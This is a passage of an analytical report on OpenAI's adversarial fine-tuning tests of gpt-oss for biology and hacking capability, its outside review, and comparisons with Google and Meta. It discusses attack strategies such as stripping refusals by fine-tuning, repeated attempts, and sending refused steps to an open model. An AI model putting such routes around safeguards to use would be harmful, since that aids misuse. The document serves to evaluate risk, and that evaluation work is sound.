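| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

The model was therefore good at answering written questions but poor at finding mistakes in laboratory work. Finding mistakes may matter more to a novice, who can look up a procedure but will not know why it failed.

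OpenAI's case that the model was below High depends heavily on the last two tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which have only 108 and 52 questions. With 52 questions, the choice of questions alone could move a score near the expert mark by about 13 percentage points either way. Wallace and colleagues say the model fell "far short" of experts at debugging procedures, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap, but a new test of the same skill could give a noticeably different result.

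OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every in-house biology test except the one on tacit knowledge, where it was one point ahead. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests, on which the two models did about equally well on average.

This comparison supports the release only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below its High threshold for biology. The model was not far below it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

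OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, it beat all three by more than chance would explain.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but did not significantly advance what open models could do. They had not fine-tuned the Chinese models or given them the same tools, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be. Testing all the models the same way would have made gpt-oss look less exceptional. This supports OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, but it also suggests that the total risk from open models is higher than the tests showed.

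OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts, and found no clear difference in biology scores.

That seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering could keep an open model ignorant of dangerous biology. But they removed every document that their strict filter flagged, while OpenAI's halving left plenty of biology for the model to learn from. A light reduction by Google may therefore achieve very little.

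### Results in cybersecurity

The extra training improved hacking ability much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The fine-tuned version did slightly better on these, but the improvement could be due to chance, and it scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also used five simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a complete attack. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded in any of them without help. OpenAI's two documents differ on whether hints were enough for a model to succeed. Wallace and colleagues expected a human professional to solve all five but did not test this.

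The paper's reasons for the small gain are convincing. The original model had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so removing refusals added nothing. Web access rarely helped. When the model failed, it was usually because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had also already trained it extensively to work as an agent.

An attacker can also simply try again. The team estimated the effect of repeated attempts with this formula:

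share of challenges solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is below 1, each further attempt adds less than an independent one would. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a company's live network would probably attract attention.

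### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour meeting with the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on debugging laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that were not available online, and corrected an older version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores. It also separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

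OpenAI explains why it turned down the other three urgent recommendations:

- **More elaborate tools in every test.** OpenAI had tried some of these and expected little further gain.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA when judging whether a model is High.** OpenAI agreed that the test was imperfect but thought that removing it would leave a major gap.
- **Measuring how far an open model could fill in for hosted models when they refuse.** OpenAI replied that its hosted models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

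The last reply describes the tests accurately but does not address the concern behind the recommendation, which is that an attacker could use a stronger hosted model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and gpt-oss for the parts the hosted model refuses. Testing with harmless questions cannot measure that risk well.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while its own table lists eight. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI first replied that it makes the decision through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology, registered in advance, but did not disclose them.

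This is a serious gap, because readers can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 but not how far either model was from OpenAI's threshold for High capability. Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI would have rated gpt-oss High if it had scored a few points higher.

OpenAI kept METR's review narrow, accepting only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and not asking whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

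### How much the test can show

Wallace and colleagues say they aimed to estimate the worst case, but they measured the most that one very good team achieved with the methods of mid-2025. The true worst case could be worse, because another attacker might do better.

They name several ways this could happen. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers had got better results by having several AI agents share the work. They also did not try further pre-training the model on the documents that had been filtered out.

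METR adds a case the study excluded, in which a biology start-up with more resources retrains the model for a legitimate purpose and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from a more capable model without paying for the retraining.

Still, few attackers have OpenAI's staff or training software, and the team tried hard to make the model much better at hacking but failed. The low score after that attempt is much stronger evidence of limited hacking ability than the same score from an unmodified model would be.

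The case for release also rests partly on marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues say they weighed it more heavily than in earlier OpenAI releases because nobody can intervene after the weights are published. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. While the work was under way, other developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI used them to support its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. Competitors' releases had made the same weights look less dangerous within weeks.

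Wallace and colleagues recognised this weakness of marginal risk and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was below High concerns absolute risk, so its case is stronger than Google's "negligible effect" argument for early Gemma models.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the release itself, writing that OpenAI had "caved under various pressures" and released open models while recognising that doing so was inherently dangerous. The fine-tuning study partly addresses this objection, since OpenAI had at least measured the danger first. It would not satisfy a critic who thinks that no company should take an irreversible step based on its own undisclosed threshold.

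The result was also soon out of date. In August 2025 OpenAI considered all existing models to be well below High in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its hosted model Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag between the best hosted and open models at about four months. If that lag held for hacking, an open model as capable as Astra could appear early in 2027, and fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss would not show whether the new model was safe to publish.

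### Has OpenAI repeated the test?

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had repeated the test on a newer open model. It does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss, and its list of releases from September to early November 2026 includes no open-weight language model.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a developer's own safety policy, according to TechInformed. LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) describes Privacy Filter, a 2026 OpenAI model that finds personal data so that people can remove it. Neither of these specialised releases gives an attacker an obvious advantage over the original gpt-oss, so OpenAI had less reason to run the full test again.

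An open model close to the High threshold will be a harder case. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that threshold if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from training a model for particular tasks.

### Google beside OpenAI and Meta

Gemma 4 31B came out eight months after gpt-oss-120b and is at least as strong in science. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reports independent tests in which Gemma scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, against 76.2% for gpt-oss-120b. In competitive programming, gpt-oss-120b has the higher published Codeforces rating, 2463 without tools, compared with Gemma's 2150.

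If gpt-oss was capable enough to justify a fine-tuning test in biology, so was Gemma 4. The case for testing Gemma 4 was stronger in one respect, because it can process images. OpenAI considered gpt-oss's inability to do so a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* doesn't mention such a test or an outside review of Gemma's dangerous capabilities, though Google may have arranged both privately. OpenAI has shown that a company can publish the scores and the general method without publishing detailed instructions. A Google study could use Gemini 2.5 Pro as its baseline, much as OpenAI used o3.

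Meta falls between OpenAI and Google, because it has promised this kind of test for open models but has not made clear how Muse Spark Open passed it.

The table compares the companies' practice up to early December 2026. The entries for Meta's framework describe version 2, from April 2026, which Meta may have replaced since then.

| | Google (Gemma) | Meta (Muse Spark Open) | OpenAI (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|---|
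| Does the framework name open weights? | Yes, in an exception that lets Google waive its security condition | Yes, in the rules for testing | Unknown |
| Rule for release | Misuse risk must be acceptable; Google may waive the security condition if benefits outweigh risks | Remaining risk must be moderate or lower, for open and hosted models alike | No release at High until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks |
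| Testing after adversarial fine-tuning | None published | Promised in the framework; unknown for this model | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity, on the 120b model |
| Published dangerous-capability scores | Detailed for Gemma 2, none for Gemma 4 | Detailed results in the model card; full report promised | Yes, before and after fine-tuning; the thresholds for High are secret |
| Outside review | None published | Unknown | Yes, of the testing method but not of the decision to release |
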